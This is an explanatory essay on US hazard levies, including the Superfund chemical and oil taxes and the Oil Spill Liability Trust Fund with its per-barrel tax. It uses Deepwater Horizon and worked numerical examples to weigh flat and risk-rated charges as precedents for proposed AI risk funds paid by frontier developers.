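# Levies on Hazardous Industries as Precedents for AI Risk Funds

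## What a hazard levy is and what it can do

A hazard levy is a compulsory tax, fee or premium that a government charges an industry for harm it causes or may cause. The law sets the proceeds aside to deal with that harm. The United States has charged oil companies a few cents a barrel to help pay for spills, coal operators a fee per ton to help repair abandoned mine land, and banks a premium to insure their deposits. Without such charges, taxpayers or victims bear the cost.

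In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the "polluter-pays principle", under which polluters bear the cost of preventing and controlling their pollution. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) extended this to accidents. It allows governments to charge certain plants special fees or taxes "on account of their hazardous nature" and spend the proceeds on preventing and controlling accidental pollution. It also allows billing the operator for pollution control after an accident, and a common fund in which operators pool the risk.

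A hazard levy can pay for harm, discourage it by making dangerous conduct more expensive, and spread losses so that an accident large enough to ruin one firm costs many firms a little. A levy that does one of these well may do another badly. *Financial Sector Taxation* (Claessens, Keen and Pazarbasioglu, eds., 2010) presents the International Monetary Fund's advice on how banks should pay for bank rescues. The Fund's staff concluded that the least distorting way to recover money already spent was a charge on each bank's past balance sheet, because no bank could reduce its bill by changing what it did next. That suits a repayment scheme, but it also means the charge cannot make any bank safer.

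Politicians and researchers have lately proposed similar funds for artificial intelligence. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, would take contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee for every large training run, based on expert estimates of the danger. An AI risk fund, as proposed, would use AI developers' money to prevent, respond to or compensate for harm from AI. The main payers would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

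### The choices behind a levy

Governments can collect before the harm or after it. Charging in advance builds a reserve and collects from every firm that runs the risk, including any that the accident will bankrupt. Charging afterwards means nobody has to guess the size of the bill. An industry pool can do this through a retrospective premium, an assessment on every member that falls due only after an accident. The IMF staff saw two drawbacks in relying on late collection alone: failed firms pay nothing, so the survivors carry the whole cost, and the bill arrives when the industry is least able to pay it. Delay is even worse with a long-tail hazard, a harm or cleanup cost that falls due decades after the activity that caused it, because the firm may no longer exist.

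A levy can be flat or risk-rated. A flat levy is a charge per unit of input, output or revenue that does not fall when the payer becomes safer. A risk-rated levy rises or falls with a measure of the payer's own risk. Flat levies are much easier to run, so Claessens and colleagues proposed starting a bank levy at a flat rate and adjusting it for risk later, though they concede that a uniform rate does nothing to make banks less risky.

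Money can go into a common pool or stay with each firm. Pooling spreads the loss, and it may be the only way to have enough money ready for rare and very large accidents. Its weakness is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. The alternative is financial assurance, which requires each firm to provide money, insurance or a bond in advance to show it can pay for later cleanup. Each firm then bears its own losses, but a demanding requirement shuts out firms that ought to operate. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses were only about $100,000, since an accident was unlikely. Requiring the owner to hold $2 million in assets would turn away some people who would willingly have paid the $100,000.

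A law that earmarks the revenue from a charge reserves it for a stated purpose. In the US budget, earmarked revenue often goes to a trust fund, which, despite its name, is an account on the government's own books. Agencies often cannot spend the balance until Congress permits it through an appropriation.

A levy can replace liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, or be charged in addition to it. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Some laws add a liability cap, a legal limit on what the responsible party must pay. Even without a cap, a firm cannot pay more than it has. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and liability deters it too little.

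### How large the charge should be

Economists' standard answer is a corrective tax, which equals the expected harm an activity imposes on others, so that the payer takes that harm into account. Expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size. In an example from Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a firm whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage owes $10,000.

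The rule applies at the margin, to how much a firm's bill changes when its conduct changes. A charge can raise exactly as much as the industry's harm costs and still set the wrong marginal rate. Claessens and colleagues note that the damage from additional activity may differ from the average damage, so the revenue from a corrective tax need not equal the damage it is meant to limit. Where marginal and average damage differ, a single rate is inadequate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that the state can instead use a schedule whose rate varies with harm.

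A firm can respond to a charge by doing less of the dangerous activity or by doing the same amount more carefully. Shavell (1980) drew this distinction between activity and care in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. For an oil shipper, activity is the amount of oil it carries. Care is training the crew, hiring a pilot boat near port, or installing sonar.

A flat levy can discourage a hazardous activity, but it gives a firm no reason to carry out the activity more carefully. Let x be what the firm spends on care each time it engages in the activity, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. The expected cost to society each time is x + p(x)h. This is lowest where −p′(x)h = 1, the point at which one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A firm charged p(x)h has the same total cost to minimize, so it chooses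 the same x. A firm charged a fixed amount t each time has costs of x + t. Since t doesn't depend on x, the firm minimizes its costs by spending nothing on care.

The central result of *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) is that firms in the model take no precautions when they are taxed only on their activity. They do choose the right amount of activity, given how dangerous it is without precautions. Real shippers have other reasons for caution, starting with the value of the ship, so the result is better read as showing that the levy gives them no additional reason to take care.

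Insurance premiums can have the same limitation. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026), who works for a start-up that insures AI risks, concedes that premiums tied only to things like company size and scale of deployment don't reward precautions. Such premiums still rise with activity, and Trout thinks that alone could slow a reckless industry somewhat. The American government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants were of this type. Trout points out that the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller reactor.

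The other way a flat levy can improve safety is through how the money is spent. If the proceeds pay for inspectors or emergency crews, the industry may become safer even though no firm has any new reason to be careful. How often this has happened is an empirical question.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. It can halve that chance by spending $2 million a year. The spending is worthwhile for society because it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, but whether it is worthwhile for the firm depends on what the firm has to pay for the harm or the risk of it.

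| What the firm faces | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Does it spend the $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levy of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | No |
| Risk-rated fee equal to expected harm | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Full liability, assets above $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
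| Full liability, assets of $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Pool of ten firms that split each loss equally | $10 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | No |

Under the flat levy, the firm pays $10 million whether or not it is careful, so the precaution only adds to its costs. Under the risk-rated fee, halving the risk halves the fee, so the precaution leaves the firm $3 million better off. A firm that is fully liable for the harm it causes, and rich enough to pay for it, has the same incentive without a levy.

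The firm with $200 million is judgment-proof. An accident takes everything it has, so its owners lose the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 billion. Cutting the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% reduces their expected loss by only $1 million a year, so they don't spend the $2 million on the precaution. The firm would need about $400 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself. A negligence rule can induce care in firms with less to lose, as Shavell showed in general terms, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. If courts counted the precaution as proper care, spending $2 million on it would remove the firm's entire $2 million of expected liability, and the firm would break even with $200 million at stake. However, victims of a careful firm would collect nothing under this rule.

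The last row of the table assumes ten identical firms and a retrospective premium. Each firm pays a tenth of the cost of every accident, including its own, so it gets only a tenth of what its precaution saves and the other nine get the rest. The firms as a group have a reason to police their members that no single firm has alone, since together they gain $5 million whenever one of them spends $2 million on precaution. Policing works only if they can observe and enforce the precautions each firm takes.

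The poorer firm will be reluctant to buy liability insurance, because $8 million of the $10 million fair premium for $1 billion of cover would go toward losses its owners would never have borne. The state can make the cover compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their clients are and to weaken them when they cannot. If the insurer can observe care, the premium falls from $10 million to $5 million when the firm takes care, and so works as a risk-rated fee. Otherwise the premium stays at $10 million, and the firm no longer has its own $200 million at stake, which had given it some reason to be careful. Shavell gave an example in 1986 with almost these numbers, in which an electric utility worth $200 million that must insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion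 might skimp on inspections and training that it would have paid for if uninsured.

The charges also differ in whether they keep the firm open. If the firm earns $8 million a year before these costs and, when run carefully, costs society $7 million in precaution and remaining expected harm, it should stay open. The risk-rated fee keeps it open and careful. The flat levy of $10 million closes it. Liability, if the firm has $200 million of assets, keeps it open but careless, causing $10 million of expected harm a year, which is more than the firm earns.

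In theory, then, the risk-rated fee is the best option on every count. A firm that could never pay for an accident can usually pay a fee based on the chance of one. But setting that fee requires knowing the chance. A court imposing liability only has to measure harm that has happened, whereas a tax authority must estimate harm that probably never will. Shavell thinks it is typically impractical for a tax to reflect everything that makes one tanker or crane more dangerous than another. The rating doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the example, the firm takes the precaution if doing so cuts its fee by more than $2 million, so it would still act if the regulator recognized only half of the improvement.

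Shavell recommends using liability as fully as possible and taxing firms for the harm it misses. In his model, liability falls short because some victims never sue, and firms can always pay. For a billion-dollar accident, firms' inability to pay is probably the larger problem, and the tax then needs more careful design. In the example, liability covers the first $200 million of harm. The other $800 million has an expected cost of $8 million a year, which a levy could charge. If the levy is a flat $8 million, the firm still saves only $1 million by being careful, so it does not buy the precaution. If the levy falls to $4 million when the risk halves, the firm saves $5 million in total and buys the precaution.

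## Superfund taxes on chemicals and oil

Superfund is the US program for cleaning up land polluted with hazardous substances, such as old factories, mines and landfills. Congress created it in the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. The National Priorities List, the register of the most contaminated places, has 1,343 sites, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). This pollution is a long-tail hazard, since some of it predates environmental regulation and some of the firms responsible have gone bankrupt. Congress made polluters liable for their own sites and taxed industry to help pay for cleaning up sites where no polluter could pay.

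### Liability first, then the fund

EPA first looks for the companies that produced or transported the waste and for the site's owners and operators. It asks them to do the cleanup and pay for it (EPA 2025). If they refuse, EPA does the work and sues them for the cost. If EPA can't find a responsible party that is able to pay, the trust fund pays. The state must then contribute 10% of the cost of a long-term cleanup, or at least half if the state or one of its local governments operated the site.

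When a polluter settles, EPA can put the money in an account reserved for that site. It had collected more than $8.8 billion this way by September 2025, not counting cleanups that firms carried out themselves. But more than half of the sites on the list have no settlement money available, and EPA can generally move a surplus elsewhere only after finishing the work at the site it came from. Tax revenue doesn't have this restriction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 1999), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the taxes paid into the fund since 1981 at about $13.5 billion.

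### What Congress taxed, and at what rate

The 1980 law taxed crude oil and 42 chemical feedstocks, the basic chemicals that manufacturers use to make many others. In 1986 Congress added a tax on corporate income and extended the chemical tax to imported products made from the feedstocks. Refineries and importers paid the oil tax, and manufacturers and importers paid the chemical tax.

Congress chose to tax feedstocks for efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). It assumed that petrochemicals and other commercial chemicals were common sources of contamination, and a tax near the start of the production chain reached most of the industry at once. A tax on waste would have required the government to measure what every plant threw away. The feedstock tax was simpler still in practice because a few chemicals produced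 most of the revenue. *Economic Impacts of Superfund Taxes* (1994), a study by Industrial Economics for EPA, found that ethylene, propylene, xylene, benzene and chlorine accounted for over 80% of the feedstock tax that firms owed from 1987 to 1991.

Congress set each chemical's rate at 2% of its estimated wholesale price in 1980, up to a maximum of $4.87 a ton for organic chemicals and $4.45 for inorganic ones. Any organic chemical that cost more than about $244 a ton was therefore taxed at the maximum. The rates did not depend on toxicity. Congress taxed mercury, a nerve poison, at $4.45 a ton, less than propylene, an ingredient of plastics. Industrial Economics compared the rates with 1982 prices and found that several inorganic chemicals were taxed at far less than 2%, for reasons it could not establish.

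| | 1980 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene, per ton | $4.87 | $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Benzene, per ton | $4.87 | $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Mercury, per ton | $4.45 | $4.45 | $8.90 |
| Chlorine, per ton | $2.70 | $2.70 | $5.40 |
| Potassium hydroxide, per ton | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.44 |
| Crude oil, per barrel | 0.79 cents | 9.7 cents | 18 cents |

The Superfund taxes are flat levies, and Industrial Economics concluded that they gave firms little incentive to produce less waste and no direct incentive to manage it more responsibly. Within Superfund, that incentive has to come from liability.

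The corporate tax had even less to do with waste. Companies in every industry owed 0.12% of their taxable income above $2 million, as calculated under the alternative minimum tax. Insurance, communications and banking firms together owed about a fifth of the tax between 1987 and 1990. Congress had wanted a much larger fund in 1986, and it got most of the extra money from this tax and from raising the oil tax more than tenfold. It left the feedstock rates almost unchanged. The chemical industry's share of the revenue fell from about 85% in the early 1980s to about 20% in 1987–1991.

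### Lapse and return

All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. EPA had spent the remaining revenue by the end of fiscal 2003, and general taxpayers then supplied most of the money. Members of Congress introduced bills to bring the taxes back in every Congress from 1995 on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021), but none passed for 26 years. In 2014 Congress repealed the expired corporate tax.

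Cleanup slowed during those years, though the missing taxes were only part of the reason. The number of non-federal sites where EPA completed work each year declined between fiscal 1999 and 2013. *Superfund*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee (Gómez 2025), reports that agency officials attributed the decline to shrinking appropriations and the difficulty of the remaining sites. Congress could have maintained appropriations without the taxes but chose not to. By 2021, construction at 49 sites had yet to begin for lack of money.

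The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 restored the chemical taxes from July 2022 until the end of 2031, at double the old rates. Consumer prices had more than tripled since 1980, so even the doubled rates were lower in real terms than the originals. The act also widened the tax on imports. Previously, officials could add a product to the taxable list only if feedstocks made up more than half of its weight or value, and the act cut that threshold to 20%. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 permanently restored the oil tax from January 2023, with annual adjustments for inflation. The tax started at 16.4 cents a barrel and is 18 cents in 2026, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026).

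Congress also gave Superfund $3.5 billion from general revenue to cover the period before revenue from the new taxes built up. That money, rather than the taxes, cleared the backlog of 49 sites.

### The forecasting failure

EPA spends each year's Superfund taxes in the following fiscal year, so the money for fiscal 2024 came from taxes the Treasury collected between October 2022 and September 2023. The government had expected about $1.7 billion from chemicals, but the first count was $472.8 million.

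| Fiscal year of spending | Chemical taxes, forecast | Chemical taxes, collected | Oil tax, forecast | Oil tax, collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,690 million | $473 million (first count) | $858 million | $732 million (first count) |
| 2025 | $1,152 million | $557 million | $1,022 million | $905 million |
| 2026 | $697 million | $1,607 million for both taxes | $895 million | (see chemical column) |
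| 2027 | $745 million | | $967 million | |

The original 2024 revenue figures for the two taxes were about $235 million too low. Gómez gives a later total of $1.44 billion. Even if chemicals accounted for all of the difference, they would have brought in only about $710 million, or 42% of the forecast.

Nobody has fully explained the shortfall. A Treasury spokesperson said that such gaps are not unusual for new taxes and that estimates would improve once the taxes had been in effect for a year (Bogardus and Borst, 2024, *Superfund tax shortfall*). EPA (2024) published the next forecast about 20 months after the chemical taxes took effect, and it was still twice what those taxes raised.

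Imports are a more likely cause of the shortfall. To calculate the tax on an imported plastic or solvent, the importer has to know how much of each feedstock went into it. A trade association for chemical distributors told Bogardus and Borst that its members were struggling with complicated IRS rules that were still unfinished. The association speculated that some importers had stopped bringing in certain products, but it had not heard of any member changing its business to avoid the tax. The list of taxable products was also ambiguous, and Bloomberg Law's *Complexities of the Superfund Excise Taxes Require IRS Guidance* warned that cautious companies might pay more than competitors that read the list narrowly. Projections for imported chemicals had been too high before. From 1989 to 1991, firms owed only 51% of what Congress had projected.

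The forecast of $1.7 billion also looks strange next to the old records. Firms owed an average of about $280 million a year in feedstock tax between 1987 and 1991. Doubling the rates on the same tonnage, and allowing for a temporary surcharge on xylene at the time, gives roughly $530 million, close to the $557 million that the Treasury collected for 2025. This check is rough because production has changed a great deal in 30 years. But the forecast required a tax base about three times as large, and the receipts don't suggest that one existed.

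The forecasts have since become accurate, mostly because the government lowered them. It expected $1.592 billion from the two taxes for fiscal 2026, and the Treasury certified about $1.607 billion in February 2026. The government expects $1.712 billion for fiscal 2027.

### What the shortfall did to the cleanup budget

The shortfall mattered because Congress had already cut Superfund's ordinary funding. EPA says the taxes were originally supposed to add to its annual appropriation, but Congress cut that appropriation by $744.5 million for fiscal 2024. EPA filled the gap with revenue from the taxes, so slightly more than half of the $1.44 billion they raised replaced money from general taxpayers. That left $696.2 million for additional work. Had the forecast been right, the same cut would have left about $1.8 billion.

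EPA still had more to spend than before the taxes returned. The appropriation and the taxes together came to almost $2 billion in fiscal 2024, compared with appropriations of roughly $1.2 billion a year before. The worry was what would happen once the $3.5 billion ran out. In Inside EPA's *Superfund Tax Receipts Fall Short, Raising Fears Of New Cleanup Backlog* (2024), a former EPA official predicted a "new backlog of unfunded construction projects." EPA asked Congress for $300 million in fiscal 2025 to supplement the tax money for long-term cleanups.

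Susan Bodine, who ran EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, was unconcerned. She pointed out to Bogardus and Borst that the program was accumulating money faster than it spent it, with an uncommitted balance that EPA expected to grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion. Much of that balance was probably settlement money that EPA can use only at particular sites. But OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* page, which reproduces federal budget records, shows that EPA also entered fiscal 2026 with $1.21 billion of uncommitted tax money from earlier years. Cleanups take years to plan and contract, so some delay in spending is normal. Still, a balance that large makes it hard to argue that the tax shortfall was what held up work in 2025.

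The program now depends on the taxes far more than it did in 2024. Congress cut the annual appropriation from about $537 million in fiscal 2024 to $283 million in fiscal 2026, and EPA began paying for its long-term cleanup program with tax receipts. In fiscal 2026, the taxes supplied about 85% of the new money from taxes and the appropriation combined. EPA would now find it much harder to absorb a forecasting error as large as the first, except by using whatever money it has left unspent.

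### Charging firms for other firms' pollution

Chemical manufacturers want Congress to repeal their tax. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, objects that firms pay it whether or not they have any connection to a Superfund site. It adds that its members have already paid to clean up sites they contaminated, covered the shares of bankrupt or defunct companies at sites with several polluters, and contributed through ordinary corporate taxes. It expects the tax to cost the industry $3 billion from 2027 to 2031 and estimates that repeal could raise chemical output by more than $300 million a year.

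Having paid to clean up its own pollution is no reason to excuse a firm from a separate charge. The more serious complaint is that a solvent firm can have to cover for insolvent ones twice, first through liability at a site they shared and again through the tax, which pays for cleanup at sites it never used. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a firm may pay more than the cost of cleaning up the contamination it caused.

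Supporters reply that the polluter should pay. Representative Frank Pallone, who fought for years to restore the taxes, said they were "successfully making polluters, not taxpayers, pay for the messes they create." Lisa Frank of the campaign group Environment America compared the principle to the kindergarten rule that children clean up their own messes. Both descriptions fit Superfund's liability rules better than its taxes, which are designed to charge others for sites where the polluter is gone or cannot pay.

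A better argument for the tax is the usual one for charging in advance, that a company may be bankrupt by the time EPA discovers its pollution. The tax is then an insurance premium for the industry, which answers the objection that the payer has done nothing wrong yet. But this argument doesn't justify charging a careful plant as much per ton as a careless one, or making today's manufacturers pay for companies that failed decades ago. The cost of cleaning up those companies' sites can fall on the chemical and oil industries, whose customers probably bear most of the tax through slightly higher prices, or on taxpayers in general. The industries are more closely connected to the pollution than taxpayers are, but through their products rather than their conduct.

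Opponents of the chemical tax also say that it hurts American producers. *Republicans revive efforts to kill Superfund chemicals tax* (Borst, 2025) reports that Representative Beth Van Duyne, who sponsored the House repeal bill, argued that the tax raised prices and put US manufacturers at a disadvantage against China. The tax on imported products should offset this disadvantage in the American market if importers accurately report what their products contain.

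Van Duyne and other Republicans introduced that bill, the Chemical Tax Repeal Act, in January 2025, and senators introduced a companion bill the next month. The American Chemistry Council was still urging Congress to pass them in April 2026. A separate Senate bill, the Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026, would end the Superfund tax on oil, according to Congress.wiki. None of these bills had become law by mid-2026, and EPA still planned to spend $1.7 billion of Superfund taxes the following year. Bodine was untroubled by the shortfall, but she warned in 2024 that without the taxes Congress would have to take the money from other programs.

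## The oil spill fund and its per-barrel tax

Oil spills, which Superfund does not cover, have their own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Until the end of 2025, the fund received a tax on each barrel of oil, charged on top of the Superfund tax on the same barrels. Congress created the fund in 1986 but did not authorize spending from it until the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The act also made spillers liable for a much wider range of losses than before.

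### Who pays, and in what order

The spiller pays first. The responsible party, normally the owner or operator of the ship, well or pipeline, is strictly liable for removing the oil and for damage to natural resources, property, profits and public services. Its only defenses are an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of certain third parties. But the law usually caps what it owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) gives these limits:

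| Source of the spill | Cap in 1990 | Cap in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,200 per gross ton, at least $10 million | $2,500 per gross ton, at least $21.5 million |
| Single-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,200 per gross ton, at least $10 million | $4,000 per gross ton, at least $29.6 million |
| Ships other than tankers | $600 per gross ton, at least $500,000 | $1,300 per gross ton, at least $1.1 million |
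| Offshore wells and platforms | $75 million, cleanup costs uncapped | $167.8 million, cleanup costs uncapped |
| Onshore facilities, pipelines and railroads | $350 million | $725.7 million |

The act required the President to raise the caps with inflation at least every three years. No administration did so before 2006, when Congress itself raised the caps for ships. The offshore cap stayed at $75 million until 2014.

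A spiller loses the cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct, or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the officials handling it.

The fund pays when the government has to act immediately, when nobody can find a spiller able to pay, and when the costs exceed the cap. Officials can draw up to $150 million a year without a new vote in Congress, so a cleanup can begin before anyone has settled who was at fault. People with uncompensated losses of property or income can claim from the fund, as can a spiller that has paid more than its cap. The government then bills the spiller for what the fund has spent, up to the cap if the cap still applies.

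Suppose a double-hulled tanker of 50,000 gross tons causes a spill that costs $300 million. The owner's liability is capped at $125 million, so the fund pays the other $175 million. If the owner caused the spill by breaking a safety rule, it owes the whole $300 million. If it has only $100 million, the fund pays the other $200 million.

In practice the government recovers little, about $7 million to $14 million a year according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. In nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party. Many of the onshore facilities that leak are abandoned or uninsured.

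### A tax that comes and goes

Congress enacted the tax in 1986 along with the fund, but collection began only in 1990. The tax has since lapsed three times.

| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995–March 2006 | None |
| April 2006–2008 | 5 cents |
| 2009–2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017–2018 | 9 cents |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020–2025 | 9 cents |
| Since January 2026 | None |

Refineries and importers also paid this tax. The rate was flat, and refineries paid the tax on crude oil rather than the firms most likely to cause a spill. It affected shipping companies only if 9 cents a barrel, about a fifth of a cent per gallon, changed demand for oil.

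The fund's balance had fallen to $485 million in fiscal 2006, after 11 years without the tax. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had reached $9.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The balance grew this large partly because Congress repealed a rule in 2008 that had suspended the tax whenever the balance passed a set amount.

A fund of that size can cover its ordinary costs without a tax. It earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than it spent, and it will receive another $76 million a year until 2031 from a civil penalty over the Deepwater Horizon spill. The tax was probably raising $450 million to $500 million a year, judging by what the Superfund tax collects from the same barrels, and most of that money was going into a reserve.

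Congress revived the tax after both earlier lapses, and KPMG's *"Oil spill tax" imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) notes that it could do so again. It had not done so by early December 2026. Bills in the previous Congress would have made the tax permanent at 10 cents, but sentiment in 2026 favored cutting taxes on oil and fuel. Ten senators backed the Pay Less at the Pump Act, the bill to end the Superfund tax on oil. Bramwell's *Gas Tax Holiday Bill on Ice Despite House Rule Fracas* (2026) reports that in September members of the House Freedom Caucus tried and failed to force a vote on suspending federal motor fuel taxes in response to price increases caused by a war.

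An opinion piece in Common Dreams attacked the latest lapse as a tax break that exposes the country to more oil pollution, including major disasters. The lapse is a tax break, but it is doubtful that it increases pollution, because the tax was a flat levy and agencies can still draw on the fund for prevention and response. The lapse does reduce the money available after a very large spill. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* raises this concern for the Great Lakes, where the group fears a rupture of the Line 5 pipeline. It offers some reassurance that the government could draw on Superfund instead, but the hazardous substances that Superfund covers do not include oil.

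The tax also left out crude extracted from oil sands, a mixture of sand and heavy, tar-like oil, even though the fund pays for spills of it. The Oil Pollution Act covers "oil of any kind or in any form", but the tax code defines crude oil more narrowly, and in 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands falls outside that definition. Producers of ordinary crude were therefore paying to cover spills of a competing product that was not taxed. The Congressional Research Service points out that the fund loses money from this only when the government cannot recover its costs from the spiller, so the sums have probably been small. It is still a basic design failure, because defining the taxed product separately from the covered hazard can easily leave a gap between them. Three bills introduced in 2025 would have taxed oil-sands crude. Closing the gap now would bring the spill fund no money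 unless Congress also revived its tax.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well beneath it leaked for almost three months. BP, the well's operator, and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars.

The law then allowed the fund to spend at most $1 billion on any one incident. Congress raised this limit to $1.5 billion in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, and no more than half of that can go to natural resource damages. The limit is meant to stop a single spill from emptying the fund. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost about 45 times today's limit and seven times the fund's balance in 2024.

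The fund survived because BP paid. BP might not have had to pay so much, since damages were capped at $75 million unless there was gross negligence, which it denied, but it waived the cap. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, attribute the waiver to political pressure, including a televised speech in which President Obama accused the company of recklessness, and to BP's need to keep selling fuel to Americans. They also thought the cap might not have held, because jurors could easily treat the size of the spill as proof of gross negligence.

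BP could pay when pressured because it was the world's fourth-largest oil company, with revenue of $297 billion in 2010. Transocean, which owned the rig, had revenue of $11.6 billion in 2009. Suppose the leaseholder could have raised only $5 billion before going bankrupt, and no other firm had to contribute. Even with no liability cap and $1.5 billion from the fund, about $60 billion of the $67 billion bill would have gone unpaid unless Congress stepped in. Some of that bill was presumably penalties rather than compensation, so victims would have lost less than $60 billion, but still many times what the fund could offer.

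The law required offshore operators to show that they could pay for a spill, a form of financial assurance, but it did not require them to be as rich as BP. The required amount was typically $10 million to $35 million, and the President could raise it to no more than $150 million.

The spiller also has to stay solvent for a long time. BP was still paying for the spill in December 2026, when it put $6.1 billion into an irrevocable trust to cover what it owed in penalties, natural resource damages and settlements with five Gulf states (MarineLink, *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments*, 2026). Until then, those payments depended on BP staying solvent.

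### Two-tier liability

Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed replacing this arrangement with one that would work even if a smaller company caused the next spill. The company that owns the lease would be strictly liable for all direct losses, with no cap and no punitive damages. Holding one company liable avoids dividing the blame among contractors, and that company could still recover money from them under its contracts. The charge for harm would have two tiers.

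The first tier is liability backed by proof of financial capacity. Before drilling in deep water, a company would have to show that it could pay perhaps $20 billion, counting its own assets, insurance and commitments from partners. That figure comes from the compensation fund that BP set up after the spill. For other industries, the proposed requirement is the largest past loss, or an amount that losses have only a 1% chance of exceeding in the next decade.

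The second tier is a yearly tax on the expected harm above the required capacity, K. If p is the yearly chance of a loss greater than K, and M is the average size of such a loss, the tax is p × (M − K). In their example, K is $20 billion, and a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing losses above that amount, which average $50 billion. The operator pays 1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion), or $30 million a year, into a federal fund that compensates victims for whatever the company cannot cover.

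The proposal relies mainly on liability because it requires less information than a tax does. It adds the tax because disasters have fat tails, meaning that the worst event on record can be several times as bad as the second worst. Perhaps no company could cover every conceivable spill, so requiring companies to do so might end drilling altogether.

For a thinly capitalized driller, the first tier would be a large improvement on existing law. Suppose the operator in the example can halve the chance of a giant spill, which saves society $25 million a year in expected losses. The operator itself saves $75,000 a year if it has $150 million at stake, and $10 million a year if it has $20 billion at stake. These figures assume that the operator bears the loss itself. If it is insured, the saving again depends on what the insurer can observe.

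The second tier adds the remaining $15 million only if regulators also notice the improvement and halve the tax. If they charge every deepwater well the same amount, the operator will turn down a precaution that costs $15 million a year and is worth $25 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser don't say how regulators would rate individual wells. They argue that regulators lack the expertise to judge drilling safety and cannot pay enough to hire people who have it, which is a problem for a tax that relies on regulators' estimates.

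Even the average risk is very hard to estimate. If large losses follow a power law, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser say disaster losses roughly do, the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x^α for some constant α. The average size of losses above K is then αK/(α − 1), and the tax is pK/(α − 1). Their example implies an α of about 1.67. At 1.2, the tax would be $100 million a year instead of $30 million, and as α approaches 1 it grows without limit. There have been too few giant spills to settle which value is right. Spills do have some maximum possible size, but then the tax depends heavily on how large regulators think that is. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call their numbers "purely illustrative" and concede that the tax leaves much more room for error than liability does.

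The cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill shows how far off an estimate can be. The proposal's $20 billion figure was chosen one year after the spill, with far more information than anyone would have about a future one, and the final cost was more than three times as high. The proposal would exclude some of that cost, such as punitive damages and indirect losses. But its rule of thumb is to base the required capacity on the largest past loss, which would put it well above $20 billion today. Fewer companies could meet that requirement, a drawback the proposal acknowledges.

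The tax would also be an unreliable source of compensation. Fifty wells each paying $30 million a year would take 20 years to accumulate the $30 billion needed for one average loss above the threshold. If each well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss each year, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens in that time. The tax could still deter carelessness even if the fund were empty, but victims would then need the government to lend the fund money or pay them itself.

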